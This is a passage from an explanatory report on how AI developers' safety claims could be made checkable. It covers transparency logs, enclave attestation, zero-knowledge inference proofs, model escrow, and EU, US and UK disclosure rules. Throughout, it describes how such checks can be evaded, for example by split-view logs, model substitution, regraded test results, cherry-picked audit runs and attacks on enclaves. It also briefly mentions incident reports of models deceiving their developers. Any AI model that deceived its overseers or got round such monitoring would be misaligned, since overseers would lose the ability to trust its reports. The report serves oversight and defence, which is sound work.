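Evidence in a log helps only if someone looks at it. According to Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025), the certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare learned of them from outsiders. Zhang's *Incident Report* (2025) described the case publicly on 3 September 2025, when three of the certificates were still valid. The trade site Red Hot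 Cyber reported that Cloudflare admitted it had not checked the logs properly, partly because its alerts missed certificates for numerical addresses. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had exploited the certificates.

### Catching a log that shows two histories

A dishonest operator could keep two versions of its log, showing a customer one in which the claim in entry 3 is 0.1% and a monitor one in which it is 1%. Each version has a valid tree and valid proofs, so neither reader alone would notice anything wrong.

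Two readers who have been shown different versions of the log can catch the operator by comparing their signed roots. If the roots cover the same number of entries but differ, the two signatures prove the deception. If they cover different numbers of entries, the readers can ask for a consistency proof, which the operator cannot produce. Laurie and colleagues do not specify how readers should compare roots, and accept that users have to trust the log on this point until a method exists.

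Newer logs use witnesses, independent parties that countersign a root only after checking that it is consistent with the roots they signed before. A witness takes few resources to run because it needs to store only the latest root of each log. Readers reject any root without enough witness signatures. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* describes 15 purpose-built witness devices held by custodians, although a single team is responsible for all of them.

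The protection against two histories depends on how many witnesses must sign. If a log requires signatures from k of its n witnesses, any two groups of k share at least 2k − n members, and the operator needs every shared member to sign both histories. Valsorda's key log requires two signatures out of three, so the overlap can be a single witness. One of the three belongs to Geomys, Valsorda's organisation, which also runs the log. In principle, the operator could use its own witness to sign both histories and show a different history to each of the two honest witnesses.

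A log of AI claims should not count witnesses that the developer or the log operator controls, though doing so may be acceptable for a demonstration. Requiring four signatures out of five would raise the minimum overlap between any two sets of signers to three witnesses, but the log could not publish if two witnesses were offline.

Customers and monitors also have to rely on the same pool of witnesses. Otherwise, an operator can show different trees to two separate sets of witnesses without anyone noticing, as a contributor to the mailing list of Sigsum, a logging project, pointed out. An operator can also hide recent entries by giving a monitor an old root. Valsorda proposes checking the date on the witnesses' signatures to prevent this.

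### What could play the browser's part

An attacker with a false certificate wants to keep it out of the logs, so browsers reject certificates that arrive without signed timestamps. Chrome has required the timestamps for all new certificates since 2018, and Firefox on desktop computers since 2025. A website whose certificate is not in a log loses visitors, so certificate authorities routinely log the certificates they issue. Software distribution also uses logs this way. According to Valsorda, the Go programming language's standard tool for downloading packages checks an inclusion proof for each one against a log that Google runs.

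No one currently enforces the logging of AI safety claims. Large customers could do so through procurement. For example, a government department could state in its tenders that it will disregard any safety figure without an inclusion proof, which takes a fraction of a second to check. However, a handful of browser makers can impose a rule on nearly the whole web, while each AI buyer decides alone and may waive the requirement to get the model it wants.

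An insurer has money at stake in whether a developer's claims are true. It could charge more for cover when those claims are not in a public log, or refuse to pay when the developer told the insurer something different from what it logged. But an insurer has leverage only over developers that need its cover, and it might accept confidential answers to its own questions instead of requiring a public log.

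A law could forbid developers from advertising safety figures they have not logged. It could also require them to log every version of their safety frameworks, which would expose silent edits like those Zhu found in nine files. The EU's AI Act already requires logging for high-risk systems, but those logs record what a system does, not what its developer claims about it.

The comparison with browsers is imperfect because an ordinary secure website cannot operate without a certificate, whereas an AI model works without a safety claim. If buyers or legislators penalised only unlogged claims, a developer could avoid the penalty by claiming less. Buyers or legislators would therefore have to list the subjects on which every developer must make an entry, even if the entry is "not tested". Buyers could introduce this requirement through procurement sooner than legislators could pass a new statute,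 but only law would reach a developer that sells mainly to consumers.

### What an entry would hold

Slides on the site of the IACR, an association of cryptology researchers, list three questions for the designer of any log: what the entries are, who can add them and who monitors them. An entry for the 0.1% claim might look like this:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Type | Claim |
| Author | The developer's legal name and digital signature |
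| System | Model version 4.2 with classifier version 7, served through the API |
| Claim | Working intrusion code in at most 0.1% of single English requests |
| Test | The published writing and grading rules, with the hash of each |
| Result | No harmful answers in 3,000 requests, with the dates and number of all runs |
| Evidence against it | Five or more failures in 1,000 randomly chosen requests |
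| Validity | 1 March to 31 May, or until a listed component changes |
| Who may test | Any registered customer |
| Confidential files | Commitment to the request file, its holder and the date of opening |
| Related entries | None |

The log operator adds the entry number and the time, and should return a signed receipt only after the entry is safely on disk. In Beshane's prototype, waiting for the disk cut the rate from about 27,000 records a second to about 240. That would be a serious drawback for a system that records every request to a model, but a log of safety claims might receive a few entries a day.

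System names have to follow a fixed scheme. If the same system is listed as "version 4.2" in one entry and "the spring release" in another, a monitor searching for the first name will miss the second entry, much as Cloudflare's alerts missed certificates for numerical addresses. Valsorda's key log converts all email addresses to lower case for the same reason.

If someone enters personal data or instructions for an attack into the log, the operator cannot delete them without breaking the tree. Valsorda solves this by putting only hashes in the tree and storing the originals separately, so the operator can remove an original while its hash still shows that something was there. Doing this for safety claims would go too far, because a developer could press the operator to remove an embarrassing sentence. It would be better to keep the text of each claim in the log entry and use hashes for attachments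 such as test requests and transcripts.

### Corrections, withdrawals and refutations

Nobody edits an entry in such a log. A correction is a new entry that refers to the old one by number and hash. Google's *Transparent Logging*, a guide to logging any sort of data, similarly describes how an entry for a partial software update can refer to the entry for the complete package it modifies. In such a log, OpenAI's correction of its HealthBench results would have been a new entry, and the mistaken one would have stayed in place. Beshane's paper makes a comparable correction in the scientific literature by citing Beshane's earlier article and stating that the released prototype did not reproduce the performance reported there.

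When a developer withdraws a claim, it gives the date from which it no longer stands by the claim. It remains answerable for the period before that date. A correction or withdrawal should be valid only if the developer that made the claim has signed it.

Outsiders must be able to post refutations, or the developer would control which evidence against its claims was published. The operator should check only the form of a refutation, since it has no special competence to judge who is right. A refutation would give the tester's name, the number of requests, the number of failures and a commitment to the transcripts. It would also cite the earlier entry in which the tester registered the test plan. Readers could then count the registered tests whose results were never reported, and allow for findings that arose by chance. The developer could respond in its own entry, for instance by arguing that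 the requests did not follow the writing rule.

These later entries help only readers who find them. As Valsorda points out, an inclusion proof shows that an entry is in the log, not that it is the latest on its subject. A salesperson could give a customer a valid proof for a claim that the developer has already withdrawn. If the log is small, the customer's software can download all of it and search for later entries that refer to the claim. Larger logs would need a searchable index that readers can verify, and Valsorda and others are developing one.

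### A true record of a false claim

If the real rate of harmful answers is 3% and the developer logs 0.1%, every hash and signature will still be valid. The log shows only what the developer claimed and when. Witnesses would not catch the false figure, because they never examine the content of entries. Beshane likewise notes that a signature on an AI record proves that the holder of a key signed a statement, not that a model ran as described. Proving what ran requires other evidence, such as hardware attestations.

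Website owners can spot false certificates more easily than readers can spot false safety claims. Google can recognise a false certificate for google.com at sight because it knows which certificates it ordered. A monitor of safety claims would have to repeat tests as well as read entries, because nobody can recognise a false failure rate just by reading it. Some claims can't be checked even in the certificate system. For example, Fina stated that it had destroyed the private keys for the twelve certificates, and Cloudflare had no way to verify this.

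The log also cannot show what nobody entered. Outsiders can find some omissions by comparing it with other documents, for example by checking whether every safety figure in a system card has an entry. If the developer has to log its planned tests before starting them, outsiders can also see which results are missing. But only someone with access to the developer's internal records of what its computers ran could find private runs that it never registered.

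## Proving which system was tested

A logged test result is useful to customers only if the developer tested the system they use. Suppose the developer of the invented model runs its 3,000 requests on version 4.2 with classifier version 7, logs the result, and then serves a cheaper system under the same name. The log entry still accurately records the test, but it no longer describes the product.

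Developers have commercial reasons to make such changes. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists several that customers cannot see: switching to a smaller model when demand is high, storing the weights at lower precision, cutting off the start of a long conversation, reducing the time the model spends reasoning, and reusing an old answer to a similar request. Any of these might change the rate of harmful answers, and a developer could make them without meaning to deceive anyone about safety.

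### Looking for a substitute from outside

A customer can compare the product's answers with those expected from the tested model. Suppose the tested model answers "yes" to a question 70% of the time and a cheaper model answers "yes" 60% of the time. If the customer knows the 70% figure, asking the question about 140 times gives an 80% chance of detecting that the cheaper model has completely replaced the tested one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm.

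Partial swaps are much harder to detect. If the developer sends only a tenth of requests to the cheaper model, the overall rate falls from 70% to 69%, a tenth of the drop that a full swap would cause. The number of trials needed grows with the inverse square of the difference, so the customer needs about 13,000 trials. Song also considers low rates of substitution undetectable from the visible text alone.

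The customer also needs a reliable figure for the tested model. Someone who recorded answers in March can show that the product had changed by April, but not which version the developer tested in February. A developer that recognises the customer's test questions can send those to the tested model and everything else to the cheaper one.

Activation fingerprints, which summarise the numbers a model computes while producing an answer, allow a more precise comparison. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) says they give statistical evidence with little overhead. But Song points out that the verifier needs the weights, the full text the model received and the random seed that determined its choice of words. A regulator might obtain all three, but customers of a closed model do not have them.

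### Attestable Audits, step by step

A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is a sealed area of a processor that runs known code on data the machine's operator cannot read. When an enclave starts, the hardware hashes the software it loads. The hardware can then sign a statement containing that hash, using a secret key that traces back to the manufacturer. The software inside can add hashes of a model, a test and a result to the statement. An attestation is a signed statement of which code, model and data produced a result.

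*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a protocol for a developer that will not release its weights and an auditor that will not reveal its questions. In an optional first stage, an enclave starts from published software, creates an encryption key and attests to it. The developer checks the attestation and sends the model, encrypted so that only that enclave can open it. The enclave compresses the model by storing its weights at lower precision, hashes both versions, and publishes an attestation that the compressed version came from the original. It then encrypts the compressed model and returns it to the developer.

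For the audit, a fresh enclave starts in the same way. The developer sends it the encrypted model, and the auditor sends it the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test in a sandbox, which prevents the test code or the model from tampering with the hashes. It releases a single overall result and publishes an attestation to a public log. The attestation ties the result to the hashes of the model, the test code and the questions. The developer never sees the questions, so it cannot train the model on them, and the auditor never sees the weights.

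The last stage links the answers customers receive to the audit. The enclave that serves the product fetches the audit attestation from the log. When the developer loads a model, the enclave checks the model's hash and stops if it does not match. A customer then sends an encrypted prompt and receives an answer with an attestation that covers the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result. If the answer contains working intrusion code, the customer can show a regulator that the audited model produced it.

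### What the prototype cost

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on AWS Nitro Enclaves, Amazon's version of the technology, that ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. They compressed the model to four bits per weight and sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, covering multiple-choice questions, summarising and toxic conversation.

The enclave version cost about 2.2 times as much per token (a word or part of a word) as the same model on an ordinary CPU with the same number of cores. It cost about 48 times as much as GPU inference, at $5.80 per 100,000 tokens against $0.12. The paper gives this ratio as 21.7, but in its table that is the ratio between the ordinary CPU and the GPU. The enclave was also roughly 100 times slower than the GPU, at 1.84 tokens a second against 202.

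Even at that speed, a one-off test is feasible. If the answers to the 3,000 invented requests average 200 tokens, the prototype can produce them in just under four days for about $35. The GPU can do so in about 50 minutes for less than a dollar. But no company could serve the public at the prototype's speed, so the stage that links customers' answers to the audit needed better hardware.

Compression also makes the tested system differ from the original. The compressed model in the enclave answered 51.4% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, against 58.9% for the uncompressed model on the GPU. Its rate of toxic answers was similar, at 2.4% against 2.6%, but 500 prompts are far too few to show whether compression changes a failure rate of 0.1%. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a developer could audit the compressed model, deploy the full one, and use the attestation as evidence that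 the compressed model approximates the full one. But the attestation proves only where the compressed model came from. A developer that wants to rely on the approximation should log it as a separate claim and test it.

### GPU enclaves in 2026

Newer hardware has removed most of this slowdown. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran the same workloads with and without protection on one machine with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. With well-configured software, protection slowed inference by about 1–3%. A model with 229 billion parameters spread over four GPUs slowed by about 1.5%.

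Unmodified software lost 30–40% of its speed in some configurations, because the CPU encrypts every instruction it sends to the GPU and the software sent many small ones. Bundling the instructions for a whole step removed most of the loss. Training lost 10–13% because the GPUs exchange more encrypted data. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company with an interest in the technology. They measured speed but did not test security or measure how long attestation takes.

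Attesting every answer separately would be slow, but *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) describes two ways to save time. The enclave hashes the weights only once, at startup, and it gathers many results into a Merkle tree so that one hardware signature covers them all. Slowness is therefore a much weaker objection to attestation than it was when Schnabl and colleagues built their prototype, at least for models that fit on one machine.

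### Attacks on the enclave and its keys

Attestation replaces trust in the developer with trust in a chip manufacturer. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) considers the origin of the signing keys the hardest part to accept. Anyone who obtains a key, or can certify a new one, can sign a false attestation for any software without using the chip. A developer that designs its own chips and enclaves would in effect be vouching for itself.

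Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that each reader can choose which attestation to trust. To fool a reader who insists on all of them, an attacker would have to compromise every manufacturer. But the weights and the secret questions would then be in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one of them could leak both. This arrangement is therefore better suited to open models and public tests.

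The chip can also leak secrets. In a side-channel attack, an attacker infers protected data from indirect signs such as timing, power use or patterns of memory access. Gloria Z cites Spectre and Foreshadow, which exploited the way processors guess what to compute next, and PlunderVolt, which altered a processor's voltage to cause errors that exposed keys. Manufacturers can patch many such flaws. Attestations include the firmware version, so a verifier can reject a machine that lacks the latest patch. This check doesn't protect against flaws that nobody has reported.

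Physical attacks matter more in safety audits than in ordinary cloud computing, where a customer mainly fears a rogue technician. A developer that wants to fake a safety test may own the building, and could attach equipment to the wires between processor and memory. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* notes that Nvidia excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what its H100 enclaves protect against. A developer could address this by running the audit in a data centre that neither it nor the auditor controls, which is probably enough for a commercial safety claim. Gloria Z is more doubtful that it would be enough for treaties between rival states, since a government might have influence over both the data centre and the manufacturer.

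### Parts the attestation leaves out

An attestation covers only what the enclave measures. The invented claim concerns a model with a classifier, standing instructions and a set of settings, and a developer can change the classifier, instructions or settings without touching the model's weights. Gloria Z reports that the security firm Trail of Bits, which audited WhatsApp's enclave-based AI service, heavily emphasized incomplete measurement as a source of weaknesses. For example, a setting that switches off the classifier would defeat the purpose of the attestation if the enclave did not hash it.

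Engineers can measure more of the system. In the design in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026), the attested software contains the expected hashes of the weights and configuration files and checks the files against them before loading the model. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), Microsoft's Azure service publishes a policy that names the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and the standing instructions. A log entry for the 0.1% claim could list the same items and the classifier.

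Frequent updates remain a problem because a developer that changes its classifier every week must either repeat the audit every week or admit that the latest version has not been audited. Automation makes audits easier to repeat, but a large test that includes expert attackers cannot run weekly. The developer could log which components have changed since the last full test and run shorter tests in the weeks between full ones. Readers would then know how much the product has changed since it was last fully tested.

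Even a complete attestation describes only one enclave. Gloria Z notes that an operator can start a second enclave on the same machine, with a different model and no monitoring, and neither enclave can detect the other. A customer who checks the attestation on every answer has good evidence about those answers but learns nothing about what other customers receive.

A verifier who wants to cover everyone could check a random sample. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a design in which devices on the network record what the machines send and receive, and the verifier gets only signed hashes of these records. The verifier later picks some records at random, and the operator has to open them inside a secure environment that both sides trust. If 1% of the records are inconsistent with what the operator declared, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including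 at least one. But the devices must capture all the traffic, or the operator can route the second model's traffic around them.

### Repeating a run exactly

Someone who holds the weights can check an answer without an enclave by running the model again with the same input. A second run often gives slightly different numbers, which can lead to different words, because computers round as they add and the order of addition can therefore change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds to 1,000, and adding another 4 leaves 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. A GPU adds millions of numbers in parallel, in an order that depends on its software and on how many requests it processes at once.

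*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) found that most of this variation is predictable. Repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results when the GPU model, the software versions, the precision of the weights, the division of work between GPUs and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) were all fixed. The exceptions were some compressed models whose software let parallel results arrive in random order. Cankaya also wrote a program that reproduces a GPU's rounding on an ordinary CPU and used it to predict the exact output of a small model on several kinds of Nvidia hardware.

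Most of those conditions stay the same from one request to the next, so a developer mainly has to record the batch size as it serves each answer. An auditor who repeats the run under the recorded conditions doesn't need to allow for small differences, because any difference means that the developer misreported something. Recording the batch size would not require slowing the model down, whereas an earlier method that made results independent of batch size reduced throughput by about 20%.

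Cankaya tested individual models under controlled conditions. A large company's service also includes tools, retrieval systems and custom code, and the company updates its software often. One unpredictable component is enough to prevent an exact repeat. Exact repetition may be a realistic requirement for a safety test, which the developer can run on a frozen copy of the system, but extending the requirement to the whole service would mean rechecking repeatability after every update.

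### Zero-knowledge proofs of inference

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a committed model produced a given answer without revealing the weights or asking anyone to trust a chip. The developer first publishes a commitment to the weights, then runs the model and constructs a proof that every step of the computation followed from the one before.

Most of that computation consists of long sums of products. A verifier checking a sum of 4,096 terms directly would have to see and add all of them. The sumcheck protocol, which Xia and colleagues list among the main building blocks of these proofs, replaces this with 12 short rounds, since 4,096 is 2¹². In each round, the prover sends a polynomial g, and the verifier checks that g(0) + g(1) equals the current total. The verifier then picks a random number r, and g(r) becomes the total for the next round. After the last round, the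 verifier needs to check only one value against the commitments.

A prover that starts with a false total has to send a false polynomial. For a sum of products of two numbers, g is at most quadratic, and two different quadratics agree at no more than two points. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) draws r from about 2¹²⁴ values, so a false polynomial has almost no chance of passing the check. For steps that are not sums, such as the functions that turn scores into probabilities, the prover shows that each input-output pair it used is in a table of permitted pairs. The prover can derive the random numbers by hashing its earlier messages instead of getting them from a live verifier, so that anyone can check the proof later.

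Producing a proof takes much longer than the computation itself. The figures below for zkLLM, an academic system from 2024, come from Xia and colleagues. The figures for Sable and for FlashProve, a system from Anthropic, come from Solberg. The three systems used different hardware and proved somewhat different things.

| System | Model | Reported proving speed | Proof size | Hides the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
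| zkLLM | 13 billion parameters | 803 seconds for 2,048 tokens | under 200 kB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | about 135 MiB | No |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick, 401 billion parameters | about 111 tokens a second, in batches | about 19 MB | Yes |

Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove an answer as to compute it, and Song puts FlashProve's overhead at 71 to 93 times the time an ordinary system needs to read the same text. By default, a FlashProve proof checks only the one token that follows a passage. The start-up Attestable reports proofs that cover 53 tokens a second for a 31-billion-parameter model, slightly more than Sable's 44 or so. However, noze notes that Attestable has not named its proof system, so outsiders cannot assess the system's security.

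An overhead of 40 times or more rules out proving every answer for most products, but a safety test needs relatively few proofs. Solberg estimates that a 4,096-token proof for a 32-billion-parameter model with open weights costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proofs for all 3,000 invented requests would cost about $190 and occupy one GPU for a little over three days. Sable's proofs leak some information, and Solberg calculates that about 20,000 of them would expose the weights of a closed model.

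These proofs also require a version of the model that computes with whole numbers, because ordinary GPU arithmetic rounds in ways that are awkward to prove. Sable's whole-number version gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions in a standard text. If the developer serves the original but uses the whole-number version for the proofs, the tested system again differs from the product.

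Song tries to close this gap by leaving the product unchanged and proving only a random sample of its computation. If half the computation is wrong, 20 samples would miss the problem about once in a million attempts. But a developer can retry in private until the sample misses the errors. Song therefore takes 105 samples from each of three parts of the computation, which keeps the overall chance of cheating successfully near one in a trillion even after 2⁶⁴ attempts. At this setting, a developer could still replace just under half the tokens in every answer and pass. Lowering that limit to 10% takes 6.6 times as many samples. Song's full prover has so far run mainly on small models, and took 450 seconds of GPU time to produce a proof for a model with 0.6 billion parameters.

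Some schemes need much less computation but give weaker guarantees. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that a zkLLM proof takes 388 seconds for a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method commits to the whole computation in under six milliseconds, but its guarantee depends on assumptions about how distinguishable models are from one another, whereas zkLLM's depends on cryptography.

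### A model hash, a sealed record and escrow

A 2026 proposal combines several of these tools to make system cards checkable. Its premise is that operating systems increasingly come with hashes that identify every component, while frontier models do not.

The proposal has three steps. First, the developer includes a hash in the identifier of each model version it deploys, and runs the model in a way that others can repeat exactly. Second, it runs the tests for the system card inside an enclave, which records the complete transcripts, the hashes of the inputs and an attestation. Third, it places a copy of the deployed model in escrow, with a holder who releases it on a schedule fixed in advance, for example once public models are more capable in every area of risk that the developer tracks. Anyone could then compare the hashes and rerun the tests. Before the release, zero-knowledge proofs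 could show that the committed model gave particular answers.

The hash is only the developer's statement about what it serves. It becomes evidence when someone can compare it with the model that produced an answer, and the escrow holder would be well placed to do this for a closed model. A customer could send the holder a suspicious answer with its recorded seed and batch size, and the holder could repeat the run without waiting for the public release. The proposal does not depend on this addition, but without it a customer of a closed model would have to rely for years on attestations or proofs.

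The comparison is already practical for open models. Tinfoil (2026), a company that sells enclave-based AI services, publishes a Merkle root of a model's weights and supplies it to each enclave at startup. Anyone can download the same weights and compute the root independently.

The escrow step is the hardest to carry out. A developer may consider its weights valuable long after rivals have overtaken them, and once the holder releases them, nobody can take them back. Someone would have to judge whether public models exceed the old one in every area of risk. The check would also come too late to protect the people who used the model. It could still deter false claims, because a developer logging a result would know that others would eventually repeat the test. They would need the old software as well as the weights, so both belong in escrow.

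### A perfect record of a poor test

None of these techniques makes a test more demanding. If the auditor's secret file contains 500 easy questions, the enclave will attest to a good score on them, and readers who see only a hash of the file cannot tell that the questions are easy. An expert with access to the file would have to judge whether the questions support the claim. The auditor could publish the rule for writing the questions and a sample of them, and release the rest after retiring the test.

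A developer could also run an audit several times and publish only the best result, with a valid attestation. Schnabl and colleagues ran the same compressed model in three CPU configurations and measured toxic answers in 2.4%, 2.0% and 1.7% of cases. They attribute such differences to randomness in how the model generates text. In their protocol, each enclave publishes an attestation of its key before it receives the model. If that attestation also goes into the public log, readers can count the starts and ask what happened to any missing results. Fixing the random seed in advance would remove the developer's reason to rerun the audit.

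### An auditor in a box

Enclaves can be used for more than benchmarks. An outside assessor may want to know whether the company trained on certain data, or whether an incident report omits something, and the answer is in documents that the company will not release. The "auditor in a box" proposal puts an open language model inside an enclave to read those documents. Both sides first sign a plan that specifies the inputs, the instructions to the model and the permitted output. The enclave runs only that plan, and the attestation shows that it did.

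The plan can limit the output to a single yes or no. If the enclave produces one such answer a week, at most 52 bits leave the company in a year, which makes it hard for the assessor to extract trade secrets through cleverly chosen questions. An assessor could use a weekly check like this to find out whether a developer trains its models on the models' own written reasoning.

The model inside the enclave can make mistakes. Under the proposal, a company can appeal a false alarm by submitting further evidence or a second question, which the enclave evaluates under the same signed rules. Deliberate deception is harder to prevent, because the model is open and the company can practise on its own copy until it finds text that misleads it. The proposed defences are to choose at random among several models and to let each side add its own filter, which the other cannot inspect. Neither defence would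 help much if the company left a damaging document out of the input.

The current demonstration works, but it lets anyone sign in as either party and is not secure enough for real data. It has also not been tested against someone trying to break it. Even a more secure version could report only on the data that passes through it. An outsider would therefore have to visit the company regularly to confirm that the box still connects to the systems the company uses, and to look for questions that nobody had thought to put in the plan.

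## What governments receive in confidence and what they publish

A developer can refuse to run an attested test or to connect an auditor's software to its files, but the EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish some safety information and report more to officials in confidence. Governments also test models themselves, but the British and American testing bodies depend on developers agreeing to take part.

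### Three disclosure laws compared

The EU's strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the AI Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. Both states place their heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

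| | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the public | Summaries of the safety framework and of the report on each model, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk | The safety framework, and a transparency report with each new model | Broadly as in California |
| For government only | The full framework, the full model report and reports of serious incidents | Summaries of the risk from internal use, and incident reports | Broadly as in California |
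| Permitted redactions | In the public summaries, details that would weaken safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security and legal duties | Broadly as in California |
| Records the developer keeps | Model documentation for ten years, incident records for five | Unredacted versions for five years | Unredacted versions for five years |
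| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

### Reports to the EU's AI Office

The AI Act requires developers of systemic-risk models to test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. A Code of Practice gives the details. Developers can sign its Safety and Security chapter to show that they comply with the Act, and those that do not sign must show it another way.

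A signatory sends its safety framework to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, within five business days of adopting it. By the time it puts a model on the market, it also sends a model report, in which it justifies the release and describes its tests, their results and its safeguards. The report includes at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. The signatory may redact these documents only where a national security law requires it to.

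The public receives only summaries, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. The summary of a model report must describe the risk assessment and the safeguards at a high level. A developer can skip the summary for a model that is at least as safe as one that has already been through the full process. The developer makes that judgment first, so a reader who finds no summary cannot tell whether the developer applied the exception correctly.

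The Code gives a developer two days to submit a first report on a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model's weights, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. These reports go to the authorities, and the Code does not require the developer to publish them.

Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines. It can also send a binding request for documents, which must state its legal basis and purpose and set a deadline. If the documents are not enough to determine whether the developer complies, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, through the API or with deeper access that may include source code. It can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

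An incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer to a request can lead to a fine of up to 3% of turnover. This provision does not cover a false figure in a launch post, although the figure may break other laws, such as those on advertising. The Act also requires officials to protect trade secrets and source code, so they cannot freely pass on what they read.

### What California and New York require

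California requires developers to disclose more to the public than the EU does, but less to officials. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. Within 30 days of a material change, they must publish the new version and their reasons for the change. This rule addresses the silent revisions that Zhu found, at least where the developer and the state agree on which changes are material.

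With each new model, the developer publishes a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results, and describes the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident of certain kinds. The developer does not have to send the state its test questions, the model's answers or its grading records.

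Developers send two kinds of document to California's Office of Emergency Services in confidence. One is a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from the developer's internal use of its models, due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. The other is a report of each critical safety incident, due within 15 days of its discovery, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state's public records law does not cover these reports. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised, aggregated account of the incidents each year, so readers may learn how often models deceived their developers but not which developers were involved.

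When a developer redacts a published document, it has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the material. A reader who sees that a company removed an evaluation result for cybersecurity reasons can at least ask the state's Attorney General to look at it. The Attorney General can seek the original for five years.

SB 53 also bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. For large developers, the ban extends to statements about whether they follow their own frameworks. It covers statements to anyone, including customers and journalists. It exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake in a test would probably go unpunished. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty.

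New York's legislature first passed a different bill and then amended it to follow California's closely. The main differences are that developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident and that the reports go to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers.

### Who would learn that the 0.1% claim was false

Suppose the developer of the invented model claims to have found no harmful answers in 3,000 requests. In fact, nine answers (0.3%) contained working intrusion code, and a manager had them regraded as harmless. The developer has signed the EU's Code and sells the model in California.

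The AI Office in Brussels receives the model report with five random samples from the test. The chance that they include any of the nine harmful answers is about 1.5%. If officials ask for 1,000 samples instead, the chance rises to about 97%, though somebody still has to read them and recognise the code as harmful. Officials who find a harmful answer can demand the grading records and then test the model themselves. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for falsifying the records it sends.

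Customers who relied on the 0.1% figure might have no way to know for months that officials doubted it. The developer's public summary can describe its results at a high level without giving the figure, and the Commission can talk to the developer before taking formal action.

No official in California receives any samples. The people most likely to discover the false claim are a customer who repeats the test and an employee who saw the regrading. The customer is unlikely to succeed, because a test of 1,000 requests would usually produce too few failures to count against the claim. The employee is better placed, because SB 53 forbids developers from retaliating against staff responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report a violation to the Attorney General. The Attorney General can then pursue the test records.

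Even then, the false figure may not break the law. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but the invented claim concerns code that a person asks for. The Attorney General would have a stronger case if the developer had written the 0.1% limit into its safety framework and then announced that it had met it, because that would be a false statement about compliance. A lawsuit would bring the matter into open court, but the penalty would be at most $1 million per violation.

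### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up its AI Security Institute (AISI) in 2023. The institute tests models before and after release but has no power to demand access to them. In its approach to evaluations, published in 2024, it said it would keep the details of its methods confidential so that developers could not prepare for its tests. It planned to publish selected results without proprietary, sensitive or national security information, and said it would not certify any system as safe.

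A published result is more useful to outsiders if it names the model. In May 2024 AISI published results for five models under colour names such as Red and Purple. Readers learned what models of that generation could do, but could not compare the results with any company's claims. That November, AISI and its American counterpart published a joint report on an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which anyone could compare with Anthropic's own account of the model.

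The institute also publishes guidance for other testers. *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports on its technical guidance about gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models.

Because testing is voluntary, AISI can lose access to a model for reasons unrelated to its own work. According to enikos.gr's *ΗΠΑ*, which relays a Politico story based on two unnamed sources, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute did not have Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1, but said it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. Anthropic had described Mythos 5.1 as available only to a group of US organisations. British officials could therefore check OpenAI's safety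 claims against their own results, but could not do the same for Anthropic's claims about Mythos 5.1.

### The US testing centre

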